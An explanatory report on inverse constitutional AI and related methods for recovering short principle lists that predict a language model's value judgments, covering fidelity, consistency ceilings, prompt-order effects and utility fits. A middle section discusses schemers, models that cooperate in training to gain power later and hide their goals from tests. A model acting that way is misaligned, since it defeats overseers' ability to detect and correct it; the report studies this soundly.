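# Recovering short principle lists that predict a model's value judgments

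## What a short principle list is and why its length matters

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make value judgments, such as when they rank two answers to the same question, take a side in a moral dilemma, or refuse a request. In recent years researchers have developed methods for condensing a large record of choices into a short list of principles in plain English, so that someone who knows only the list can predict many of the choices. They have mostly tried these methods on people's choices, but the methods can also be applied to a model's choices to produce a list that describes the model. The number of principles needed, and how much each extra one improves the predictions, might also show how complicated the model's values are, though this is a much less secure use of the list than describing the model.

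A small invented case shows what is involved. A model compares ten pairs of answers and picks the better one each time. In four pairs one answer contains a factual error, and the model picks the other. In four more both answers are accurate, and the model picks the shorter. Someone reading the record writes down two rules:

1. Prefer the answer without factual errors.
2. If both are accurate, prefer the shorter one.

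The rules predict the model's choice in eight cases out of ten. They miss one where a user who had just lost a parent wanted help writing to relatives, and the model picked the longer, gentler reply. They also miss one where a user asked how many paracetamol tablets are safe in a day, and the model picked the longer answer, apparently because it added a warning about the liver.

Adding a rule for bereavement and a rule for medicines would bring the list to four rules and the score to ten out of ten. A single extra rule, "care for the user comes before brevity", would also fix both misses, but the reader would have to work out when care calls for more words. Ten rules, one per pair, would also give a perfect score, but they wouldn't help the reader predict what the model will do with an eleventh pair.

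In this report, a *value judgment* is a model's observable choice on a question of better or worse: a preference between answers, a side taken in a dilemma, or a refusal. This definition applies whether or not models have values in the sense that people do. The *target model* is the model whose judgments one wants to predict. A *principle* is one rule in ordinary language that favours one option over another, and a *constitution* is a list of principles for judging or training a model.

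A principle list used for prediction is a *surrogate*, a simple model fitted to imitate the decisions of a complex one. Surrogate modelling predates chatbots. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) describes it as treating the original model as a black box and fitting rules or a tree to its inputs and outputs. Once the rules start to sound plausible, it is easy to forget that the surrogate is separate from the model it imitates.

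### Fidelity to a model and agreement with people

The score for a surrogate is its *fidelity*, the share of unseen cases on which it gives the target model's own answer, right or wrong. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) writes the share of matches as

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(y_i = \hat{y}_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the target's answer on case $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's answer, and $\mathbb{I}$ counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

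Fidelity has to be measured on unseen judgments. The eight out of ten in the example is not yet a fidelity, because whoever wrote the rules had already read all ten cases. A *held-out test* sets some judgments aside before anyone writes a rule and scores the rules only on those. In one experiment on human choices, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derived principles from 65 pairs of answers and scored them on 65 others. For two individual users it had only nine and twelve choices, too few to split, so it scored the principles on the same choices it had derived them from. Scores of this second kind show that a list can summarise past choices, but they are weak evidence that it can predict new ones.

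A list's fidelity to a model can differ considerably from its accuracy against human labels. Suppose the ten pairs are held-out cases and the two rules came from an earlier batch. People label the same pairs and disagree with the model on three of them. In all three, both answers are accurate, but the model chose the shorter one and people chose the longer. The rules still match the model on eight pairs, but they match the people on only five. A list that matched the people perfectly would match the model on seven, so the two rules describe this model better despite their lower accuracy against human labels. If the model tended to pick flattering falsehoods, a faithful list would have to include that tendency.

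Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related gap in neural networks that predict numbers. Simple surrogates could agree closely with a network yet lose its accuracy advantage over simpler methods. In several cases they did worse than a straight-line model fitted directly to the data. These were not language models, but a principle list can also have high average agreement with a model while missing the judgments that matter most. In the invented example, the two missed cases are arguably the ones where the user had most at stake.

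Most published tests of principle lists use human labels, including the tests on real-world datasets in Findeis and colleagues and those in the follow-up by Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Their results are evidence of how well the methods work, but they don't measure any target model's values.

### From principles to judgments, and back

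The practice of steering a model with a short written list goes back to *constitutional AI*, a training method that Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. The model criticised each reply using a principle picked at random from the list, then rewrote it. The researchers trained the model further on the rewritten replies. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies and chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers combined those choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a scoring model, whose scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). People supplied no labels for harmlessness. About ten principles were enough for work that had previously taken tens of thousands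 of human labels, and Bai and colleagues remark in a footnote that such a small amount of information deserves careful study.

Anthropic has since stopped using a bare list of principles. The constitution it published in January 2026 explains its reasons at length, because Anthropic believes a model needs to understand why certain behaviour is wanted in order to handle new situations. The document still includes a few fixed rules for the highest stakes. Willison (2026) puts its length at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. The length of a training document does not determine how long a list is needed to predict the resulting model's behaviour. Ten rules might predict most of what a model does after training on 35,000 tokens. It might take hundreds to predict a model trained on only ten rules, because that model also learned from the rest of its training.

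The inverse problem starts from the judgments and looks for the list. Findeis and colleagues define the goal as finding the constitution of at most *n* principles with which a language model reproduces the largest share of the original choices. Their algorithm has a language model propose principles from examples and keeps those that test well. They call the result a "lossy" compression, meaning that it loses detail, and they do not expect it to be unique. Kostolansky's MIT thesis, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), posed the same problem under the same name. Kostolansky grouped similar preference pairs, hoping that each group would reveal a principle, but the groups followed topics instead. Grouping by topic doesn't isolate principles, because two choices about cooking can follow different principles and the same principle can apply to both cooking and tax law.

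A model's own list of its principles may not match its conduct, and the length of that list depends heavily on style. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence of "moral hypocrisy" in language models, meaning gaps between the principles they endorse in the abstract and their verdicts on concrete cases. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in all six models' prompts, but Claude Opus 4.5 typically wrote 90 to 280 words, while one GPT-5.1 prompt grew to about 2,800. The extra length doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 had proportionally more values. It came from accumulated permissions for positive internal states, in runs where Stroganov had asked the model to make itself happier.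 In one revision that GPT-4o described as a significant improvement, it kept the same eight-section outline and swapped labels and adjectives. Stroganov measured what the prompts said and not what the models did with them, so a list recovered from judgments would be a different kind of evidence.

### Description length

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify something in a fixed language. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise random, so it can be shortened by some fraction but no further. Regularity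 in a sequence is what makes a shorter description possible. A model's judgments presumably resemble the third sequence, with some pattern that rules can capture and a remainder that has to be listed case by case.

The ideal version of the measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that prints the data and then stops. It is uncomputable, meaning that no program can find that shortest program for every possible set of data. It also depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages provably changes the length by at most a constant, however long the data are, so the choice of language hardly matters for long data. For small samples, however, the constant can dominate the result.

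Grünwald's practical remedy is a more restricted language, in which the shortest description can always be computed but some regularities are missed. A list of English principles is also a restricted language, but an unusual one because its length depends on what the reader already knows. "Prefer the less harmful answer" can be five words long only because the reader knows what harm is. Any length assigned to such a list is therefore relative to a particular reader, which is usually itself a language model with billions of parameters.

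### Why anyone wants a number

Interest in simple values comes from a dispute about where training leads. *Value systematization*, an essay on AI risk, describes a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Its human example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. Similarly, a model that began by valuing curiosity, extra tools and stockpiled resources might end up valuing power over the world. The change could come from training, since neural networks tend towards simple solutions, or from the model reflecting on how its values fit together. The essay also gives reasons to doubt this. AI systems may need simplicity less than human brains do, because brains are short of space and data. A simpler value may also require more complicated strategies, leaving the system as a whole no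 simpler.

Carlsmith examines a more specific version in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*. A *schemer* is a model that cooperates during training in order to gain power later. A huge variety of goals could motivate this, including very simple ones, so a training process that favours simple goals might favour schemers. Carlsmith doubts that the effect is large. Suppose a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. Fifty bits are enough to specify any one of them, so if each bit takes one parameter, the simplest schemer saves at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects a related argument that schemers are likely just because so many goals would produce one.

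Much of this depends on what "simple" means. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of the program one would get by rewriting a network's algorithm in a language such as Python from the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm, and is unwilling to assume that a deeper, objective simplicity underlies both. *Value systematization* also calls for a better notion of simplicity. Without an agreed measure, the claim that training simplifies values is hard to test. Principle lists are attractive because one can count the principles. If a model's values become simpler over training, a list of fixed length should, other things equal, predict more of its judgments late in training than early on.

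### Predicting, explaining and measuring

Researchers may use a principle list to predict a model's judgments, to explain what caused them, or to measure how complex the values behind them are. A list that predicts well does not necessarily explain the causes of the judgments or measure the complexity of the values.

A principle can predict a model's choices without explaining them. Suppose that in the four invented pairs of accurate answers, the longer one always closed with an offer of further help. Then "prefer the answer without a closing offer" would predict those four choices exactly as well as "prefer the shorter one", and more pairs of the same sort would never show which principle the model uses. To find out, someone would have to add the offer to the short answer, change nothing else, and see whether the model switches. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions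 may fit the same data equally well, and that a good fit cannot show that the people who made the choices used those principles. Some of their own lists included a preference for verbose or redundant answers, which the labellers probably never consciously held.

When a language model reads the list and gives the verdict, it can fill gaps in the list from its own background preferences, as Clifford and colleagues point out. Part of the accuracy then comes from that model rather than from the list. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a similar problem when researchers study an open model as a stand-in for a closed one. The two models can make the same predictions even when different parts of the input drive them.

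Measurement is harder still. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online essay about human values, proposes a test that resembles counting principles. If values have few dimensions, predictions should stop improving much after a modest number of comparisons, perhaps 150 for ten dimensions, though the author says he or she is not confident in these numbers. A commenter replied that few dimensions need not mean a short description. A model may well have a single internal direction for "elephant", but a number giving a position along it would not explain elephants to an alien who had never heard of them. A principle has the same problem, because understanding its few words depends on what the reader already knows.

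A search for rules can also miss a shorter list that works. Suppose that in the two cases the original rules got wrong, bereavement and paracetamol, the *shorter* reply had the closing offer. Then "avoid factual errors, and otherwise avoid closing offers" predicts all ten choices, and the four-rule list was long only because its author had chosen the wrong feature. The length of a known list is an upper limit on the length needed for those cases and that reader, and the true minimum may be much lower.

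The shortest list that predicts a model's judgments also doesn't have to resemble the goal that produced them. Carlsmith uses "maximize hydrogen" as a toy example of a very simple goal that a schemer might have, though he doubts that training would produce it. If such a model existed and hid its goal well, its answers under test would look like those of an honest and helpful assistant. The best list would then be about honesty and helpfulness. It might predict nearly every judgment, but we could learn nothing about the hydrogen goal from its length.

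## Collecting a model's judgments and finding the highest accuracy possible

A search for rules starts from a record of the target model's judgments. To collect it, researchers must choose what kind of judgment to ask for, which cases to use, how to word the prompt, how often to repeat each question, and which cases to hold out for testing. These choices influence which rules the search finds. They also limit how accurately any list can predict the judgments, because a model that sometimes changes its answer to the same question is partly unpredictable.

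### What to ask

Most recent studies make the model choose between two options. Earlier ones often used questionnaires, but the results shifted with the language of the prompt and the order of the questions, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) recounts. Models also tend to use rating scales inconsistently, and a choice between two options doesn't require one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world in each prompt, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty, and told the model to answer only "A" or "B".

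Some dilemmas are closer to what users ask about. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models judged the posts, and could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. A list of principles that predicts one of these five verdicts may need to be longer than one that predicts a choice between two answers.

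A rating carries more information than a choice, but a model's ratings may be inconsistent with each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay $40 for a lamp and $25 for a clock, it should also estimate that the same person would pay $15 to swap the clock for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested relations of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They concluded that no single *utility function*, which gives each option one number for how desirable it is, can faithfully summarise the models' answers. Their models were estimating other people's preferences, but the same check would work on a model's own ratings.

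Some methods of collecting judgments erase refusals. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 trolley problems in which a driverless car must hit one of two groups. If a model refused or ignored the answer format, they asked again, up to ten times in all. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, counted each unusable reply as half a vote for each option. Both methods make sense for finding which option a model favours, but anyone who wants rules for refusals needs to record them as a separate outcome. Refusals to judge can be common. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only the dilemma, with no instruction to reach a verdict, 21% of the replies contained no verdict.

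### The pool of cases

The choice of dilemmas can make a single rule look sufficient. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) generated 1,730 dilemmas that each set two values against each other. On average, the more consistent models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time, but mercy over justice only 68% of the time. "Put truth before loyalty" would therefore predict nearly all of their choices in the first group of dilemmas, while "put mercy before justice" would get almost a third wrong in the second. These percentages include only dilemmas where a model gave the same answer to four versions of the prompt, so they exclude the least settled cases.

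Average accuracy can hide rare conflicts. Suppose a pool has 1,000 pairs of accurate answers. The model picks the shorter answer in 950 pairs and the longer one in the other 50, which all involve bereavement or medicines. The rule "Prefer the shorter answer" scores 95% but misses all 50 of those cases. In a pool with 500 pairs of each kind, the same rule would score 50%, and adding an exception for bereavement and medicines would raise accuracy by 50 percentage points instead of 5. The model is the same in both pools, which is one objection to using such scores to measure its complexity.

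Published pools contain many easy cases. Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes include both the gift of a horse and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, which can be ranked without subtle values. Zhou and Ackerman had models choose between saving different numbers of people or animals. When both options involved the same group, the models almost always chose to save the larger number. Predictions of held-out choices were 98.6% accurate for people of different religions, where the numbers ran from 1 to 1,000, and 92.1% accurate for policy proposals, which had no numbers to compare. Part of that difference probably comes from pairs where the choice can be predicted from "save more lives" alone.

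The pool of cases can also change the kind of reason a model gives. In Samway and colleagues' trolley problems, models appealed more to consequences when the groups differed in size and more to duties and fairness when the groups were the same size. A researcher who used only unequal groups might recover "save the larger group" but not learn how the model chooses between equal ones. It helps to sort cases by type before the search and to report fidelity for each type as well as overall.

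### Wording and order

Changing the prompt can change a model's verdict on the same dilemma. In their standard prompt, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. Without instructions, the models blamed the narrator in 9% of cases instead of 38%. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Trivial edits to the story, such as a change in the weather, changed only 7.5%, about as many as changed when the models were given the same text again.

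A list of principles extracted under one prompt describes the model's judgments under that prompt. To find rules that apply more widely, researchers have to collect judgments under several wordings of the prompt and check that the rules hold for each.

Forced choices also have to appear in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather receive $3,000 or a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. Asking the $3,000 question in only one order, even repeatedly, would have made GPT-4o appear to firmly prefer the money or the car, depending on which came first.

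When a model chooses the same letter in both orders, Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference between options when it has to pick one. They average the answers from the two orders, so always answering "A" counts as a 50–50 split. In support, they show that a utility model fitted to the averaged data predicts held-out choices much better than one fitted without averaging.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) give reasons to be wary of averaging. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation at six levels of severity. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's blocks, the violation that ranked worst in one order came second from the bottom in the other. When they averaged over both orders and all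 six levels, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same tidy ranking, but the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones.

Indifference could also explain much of this. A model followed one ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 of 60 sets of choices. If the models are close to indifferent, the averaged ranking makes weak preferences among values look firm. For rule extraction, it is safer to record the two orders separately and mark a pair as undecided when the model's choice flips between them.

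For stronger models, the order of the options often matters less than the wording of the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same choice in both orders in 96.1% of Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas. Agreement fell to 82.7% when they added two prompts that asked whether one action was better than the other. They ran the models at *temperature* 0, which removes nearly all randomness from the choice of words, so chance can explain little of the drop.

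Training can also reduce order effects without making the judgments better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a model on moral arguments that the model graded itself. The model became more decisive and less sensitive to order, but it was still sycophantic and sensitive to reframing.

### Repeats and the consistency ceiling

At ordinary sampling temperatures, a language model generates words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The *consistency ceiling* is the highest accuracy that any list of principles can reach given this inconsistency. Researchers can estimate it by asking the model the same question more than once.

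Suppose that on each case the model gives its usual answer with probability $p$ and the other answer with probability $1-p$. Two independent samples agree if both are the usual answer or both are the unusual one, so the rate of self-agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If the model's answers to the same case match 82% of the time, then $p$, the probability that it gives its usual answer, is 0.9, because $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. The best possible list always predicts the usual answer, so it will be right about 90% of the time on single answers. The cases contain no information that could predict when the other 10% will occur.

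The highest accuracy a list can reach is above the rate at which the model repeats its own answers. A rerun matches the model's earlier answer only 82% of the time, because either answer may be the unusual one. A list with 88% fidelity would therefore predict the model's answers better than a rerun does, and it would be within two points of the maximum.

This calculation assumes that every case is equally uncertain. At the other extreme, the model might always give the same answer on 64% of cases and choose either answer with equal probability on the other 36%. Self-agreement is still 82%, because answers to the random cases agree half the time. The best list would predict all of the settled cases and half of the rest, for an accuracy of 82%. So when overall self-agreement is 82%, the highest possible accuracy is between 82% and 90%. In general, for self-agreement $a$, it is between $a$ and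 $\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\right)$. Locating it within this range requires sampling each case several times.

In practice, uncertainty seems to vary between cases. Across all their edits to the stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts blaming only the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for verdicts blaming no one. Verdicts were also most likely to flip after an edit in cases where a model's verdicts on the original text varied. So a ceiling calculated with the same $p$ for every case is probably too high.

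Predicting the model's majority answer over several samples raises the ceiling. If $p$ is 0.9 on every case, the majority of three samples is the usual answer 97.2% of the time, and the majority of five is the usual answer 99.1% of the time. With enough samples, the ceiling approaches 100%. Extra samples don't help with true coin tosses, because the majority of five tosses is as unpredictable as one toss. In the example with 36% coin-toss cases, the ceiling stays at 82% for any odd number of samples. Dropping those cases would raise the ceiling only by changing the pool. The majority answer also shows what the model tends to choose, while a user sees a single answer, which may differ.

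Some models are very consistent under a fixed prompt. At a temperature of 0.4, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's dilemmas, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. If a model gives its usual verdict with probability $p$, three runs all give that verdict with probability $p^3$. Taking cube roots therefore limits the accuracy of predicting a single answer to at most about 98.7% for GPT-4.1 and 95.3% for DeepSeek V3. These ceilings apply only to that prompt and temperature, and they don't account for the fifth or more of verdicts that changed when the instructions were moved, or for mistakes by the model that later applies the principles.

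The number of repeats varies between studies. Mazeika and colleagues took ten samples per prompt, Samway and colleagues took five, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva took fifteen on a subset of 200 dilemmas. Wasson and colleagues needed no repeats because they read off the probability that the model assigned to each option as the first token of its reply. This method is precise and takes little compute, but it captures the answer before any reasoning, and models that reason first may decide differently. Reasoning doesn't guarantee stable answers either, since four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a comparison across prompts.

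### Training cases and test cases

Every copy of a case, including both orders, all wordings and all repeats, has to go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the data used for the search will include the answers to some of the test questions. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) held out all comparisons of a given pair together.

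Even then, both items in a held-out pair will usually have appeared in training pairs. That is enough for testing a ranking of known items, but principles are supposed to work on new ones, so a stricter test holds out whole items or topics. The test set also needs to be fairly large. With 100 independent cases and a fidelity of 80%, the standard error is four percentage points, which may be more than one extra rule adds. With 1,000 cases, it is about 1.3 points. The consistency ceiling should be measured on the same test cases, since the training cases may be easier or harder.

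### Whether the judgments fit together

A model can repeat each answer reliably and still contradict itself between cases. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no single ranking can reproduce all three choices. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such contradictions in 23 models by fitting utilities to their choices. Each outcome $x$ receives an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability that the model picks $x$ over $y$ is

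$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ turns the standardised gap into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome about 84% of the time. The fit improved with model scale, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Zhou and Ackerman repeated the exercise with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

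These results suggest that the model's judgments have plenty of regularity for rules to capture. But a table of utilities is long, since 500 outcomes require 500 averages and 500 variances, and it gives no predictions for outcomes outside the table. It is still useful as a benchmark, because a principle list that scores far below it on the same pairs has missed some of the regularity.

Chawla and colleagues dispute the idea that a model's choices reflect one ranking plus some noise. If they did, and A beat B 70% of the time and B beat C 60% of the time, then A would have to beat C at least 70% of the time. They tested this in seven open models, using four prompt wordings and both orders of the options, and found violations too large for noise to explain in nearly every combination of model and task. Significant violations remained when they held wording and order fixed. In one dilemma about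 whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose the male athlete over the male executive, the executive over the old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

Their alternative is a mixture of several rankings, with each answer drawn from one of them. In most cases it predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and isotope half-lives. If a model works this way, two contradictory principles may each describe a share of its answers. No fixed list could then predict individual answers to the disputed cases with high accuracy.

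A mixture of rankings may reflect confusion rather than plural values. Several rankings were needed to describe even DeepSeek-R1 14B's judgments about the populations of American cities. Two of them put Denver third, and the dominant one put it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and some of the moral results could have a similar cause. A mixture also doesn't always help. Of Wasson and colleagues' 60 sets of choices, 36 fitted a single ranking, in the loose sense that the model followed it at least half the time on each pair, and only 13 fitted a mixture.

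Chawla and colleagues also disagree with Mazeika and colleagues less than it seems. Their condition is stricter than the absence of cycles, and triples drawn from a pool of outcomes as different as asteroids and kayaks will seldom produce a cycle. Chawla and colleagues also tested fairly small models, and one of the largest, Gemma 4 31B, needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas. Together, the results suggest that large models rank very different outcomes coherently but are much less reliable on close calls.

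*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (Seror, 2025) tested the coherence of models' moral judgments with a method from consumer economics. Each of 39 models rated its agreement with five moral claims, for example that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, the model chose one of 100 combinations of ratings that all met the same constraint, and the constraint changed between rounds. A constraint might mean that agreeing more with one claim required agreeing less with another, much as a budget makes a shopper give up one good to buy more of another. Seror then checked each model's choices for contradictions and compared its score with scores from random choices among the same options.

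Seven of the 39 models beat 95% of the random datasets, and two of those beat 99%. About two models would pass the 95% test by luck, so the result is evidence of some structure, but most models failed. The test was demanding, since the 100 options might not include the one a consistent model would have chosen. But a model could pass it with little moral principle. The successful models' estimated ideal answers were mostly near the middle of the scale. A model that always chose the combination closest to the middle would have looked perfectly rational, and the shortest accurate rule for it would be "avoid strong opinions".

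A single direction in a model's internal activity can track its value judgments. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-14B 175 value statements to support or oppose. One direction explained 26.3% of the variance at one layer and correlated at 0.89 with the model's final choice. When they pushed the activity along this direction, the model's judgments moved with it. The same direction also tracked whether simple factual claims were true, such as "a" coming before "b" in the alphabet, so it seems to represent how far the model agrees with a statement. A principle list has to predict that agreement, and the direction alone doesn't reveal which features of a case led to it.

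A model's judgments in one format may also poorly predict its judgments in another. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared ten small models' choices in everyday dilemmas with the order in which the same models presented arguments in longer answers. The value rankings from the two sources correlated only weakly. Some of this mismatch may come from the measurement, since an argument's position in an answer is only an indirect sign of how much weight the model gives it. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) found that inconsistency in moral reasoning reached 78% in the most extreme settings, though it used only a few scenarios.

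Zhou and Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities matter outside the choice format. They told each model that a winning essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who could not see the outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models could do better work when prompted to. Rules that predict a model's forced choices almost perfectly may therefore not help predict how well it will write for a cause it ranked highly.

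## Extracting candidate principles with inverse constitutional AI

With a record of judgments in hand, the next job is to find principles that reproduce it. *Inverse constitutional AI*, or ICAI, has a language model guess the reasons behind individual choices and then tests each guess on many other choices. The list that Findeis and colleagues are looking for is

$$C^{*}=\underset{|C|\,\le\, n}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\bigl(y_i=\hat{y}_i^{M}(C)\bigr)$$

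where $|C|$ is the number of principles in a constitution $C$, $y_i$ is the original judgment on pair $i$, and $\hat{y}_i^{M}(C)$ is the judgment that a language model $M$ makes on that pair after reading $C$. The sum counts matches, as in the formula for fidelity.

The limit $n$ applies to the number of principles, regardless of their length, so a principle with three exceptions still counts as one. The definition also includes the model $M$, so the best list for one model may not be the best for another.

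Checking every list is infeasible because with 400 candidate principles there are about 83 billion ways to choose five, and scoring each list would take a new round of judgments from $M$. ICAI instead tests the principles one at a time and builds the list from those that score best individually, so it may miss a better combination.

### From one choice to a tested principle

ICAI needs a *discoverer*, a model that proposes principles from examples, and an *annotator*, a model that takes one principle and one case and labels which option the principle favours, or that it does not apply. In a study of biases in human preference data, Findeis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for both roles and generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs of answers, including "Select the response that provides a numbered list format".

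A principle like this begins as a guess about a single pair. The discoverer receives both answers and the judge's choice, then proposes rules of at most ten words that might explain the choice. If the winning answer has a numbered list but is also longer and friendlier, the discoverer may propose a rule for each difference. By default, the discoverer gets two prompts for every pair. One is for likely reasons behind the choice. The other describes the judge as looking for bad answers and is for rules that pick out bad traits.

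Because the discoverer works on each pair separately, it produces many near-duplicates, such as "uses numbered points" and "organises the answer as a list". In the second step, an embedding model turns each candidate into a vector, a list of numbers, so that candidates with similar meanings have vectors close together. A clustering algorithm then sorts the vectors into groups. The third step picks one principle at random from each group. If there are too few groups, different ideas will end up in the same group, and good principles might never be tested.

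In the fourth step, the annotator reads a pair of answers and a batch of principles, then votes on each principle separately. Findeis and colleagues ran this step on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of answers with human labels. The numbered-list principle applied to 12.2% of the pairs (its *coverage*) and matched the human preference in 73.4% of those, or about 58 of 79.

The last step filters the candidates. It drops principles that do more harm than good and, by default, those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes. For $N$ pairs, coverage $r$ and accuracy $a$, this score is

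$$N r\,(2a-1)$$

The numbered-list principle scores 37. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applies to 80.4% of pairs but is right in only 52.2% of them, so it scores 23. A principle favouring concise, structured answers applies to nearly every pair and scores –33. One about ignoring personal preferences is right every time but applies to only about three pairs. In this study, Findeis and colleagues picked out the interesting principles by hand after testing, but their default filter would have kept the numbered-list principle.

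The 10% rule helps remove principles that fit only by chance, but it also removes principles for rare situations. In the invented example from the start, a principle about bereavement fixed one of the two misses. The 10% rule would drop that principle from any pool where fewer than one case in ten involves a death, no matter how reliably the model followed it.

Scoring principles separately also overrates duplicates. A principle about bullet points might score nearly the same as the one about numbered lists, on the same pairs, and add almost nothing to it. Findeis and colleagues offer an optional second round of clustering to reduce this duplication. Clifford and colleagues instead build the list one principle at a time, always adding the one that most improves a majority vote of the principles on the training pairs. Their lists were less repetitive but no more accurate on new human labels.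 This method scored 70.5% on the training pairs, against 66.8% for ranking principles separately, but 61.5% against 62.7% on held-out pairs.

### Tests on invented rules and human labels

Findeis and colleagues ran their main experiments with the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Current models are much stronger and would probably propose better principles and follow them more reliably. To score a constitution, the researchers gave it to an *executor*, meaning whatever turns a list into predictions. Here the executor was a language model told to follow the rules where they applied and otherwise choose at random. They also asked the same model to pick the better answer without a list, and its accuracy on that task is the *empty-list baseline*.

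The researchers first tested inverse constitutional AI on labels that followed rules they had chosen. Each dataset had 30 pairs of answers, ten for each of three rules. In one dataset, the rules were arbitrary preferences for cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. GPT-3.5-Turbo matched 37.8% of these labels without a constitution and 86.7% with a five-principle constitution. In another dataset, the rules favoured rude, useless and false answers, and agreement rose from 0% without a constitution to 84.4% with one. These figures are averages over six runs, and the researchers scored each constitution on the same pairs they had used to generate it.

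The best list for the cats-and-colours data included an instruction to prefer answers about blue, the reverse of the rule stated in the paper. The list scored 97%, but it could have scored at most 67% if it had got every colour pair wrong. The labels therefore probably favoured blue, which would mean that ICAI's list describes them more accurately than the paper does.

AlpacaEval was a harder test because its labels were the majority view of four human annotators, and the researchers extracted the constitutions from 65 pairs and scored them on 65 held-out pairs. GPT-4o agreed with 72.6% of the test labels without a constitution and only 68.5% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo improved slightly, from 64.9% to 67.4%. Both models already agreed with most of the annotators' preferences, so a constitution gave them little new information.

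To test whether the principles carried any information, Findeis and colleagues flipped every label, so that the "preferred" answer was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o agreed with the flipped labels 26.9% of the time without a list of principles and 66.4% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached only 39.5% with lists that GPT-4o had written. In a rerun with 324 training pairs and 324 test pairs, GPT-4o's agreement was 33.8% without a list and 61.5% with one. A small reward model (a network that scores answers) never beat chance on the flipped labels, even after fine-tuning on the same training pairs.

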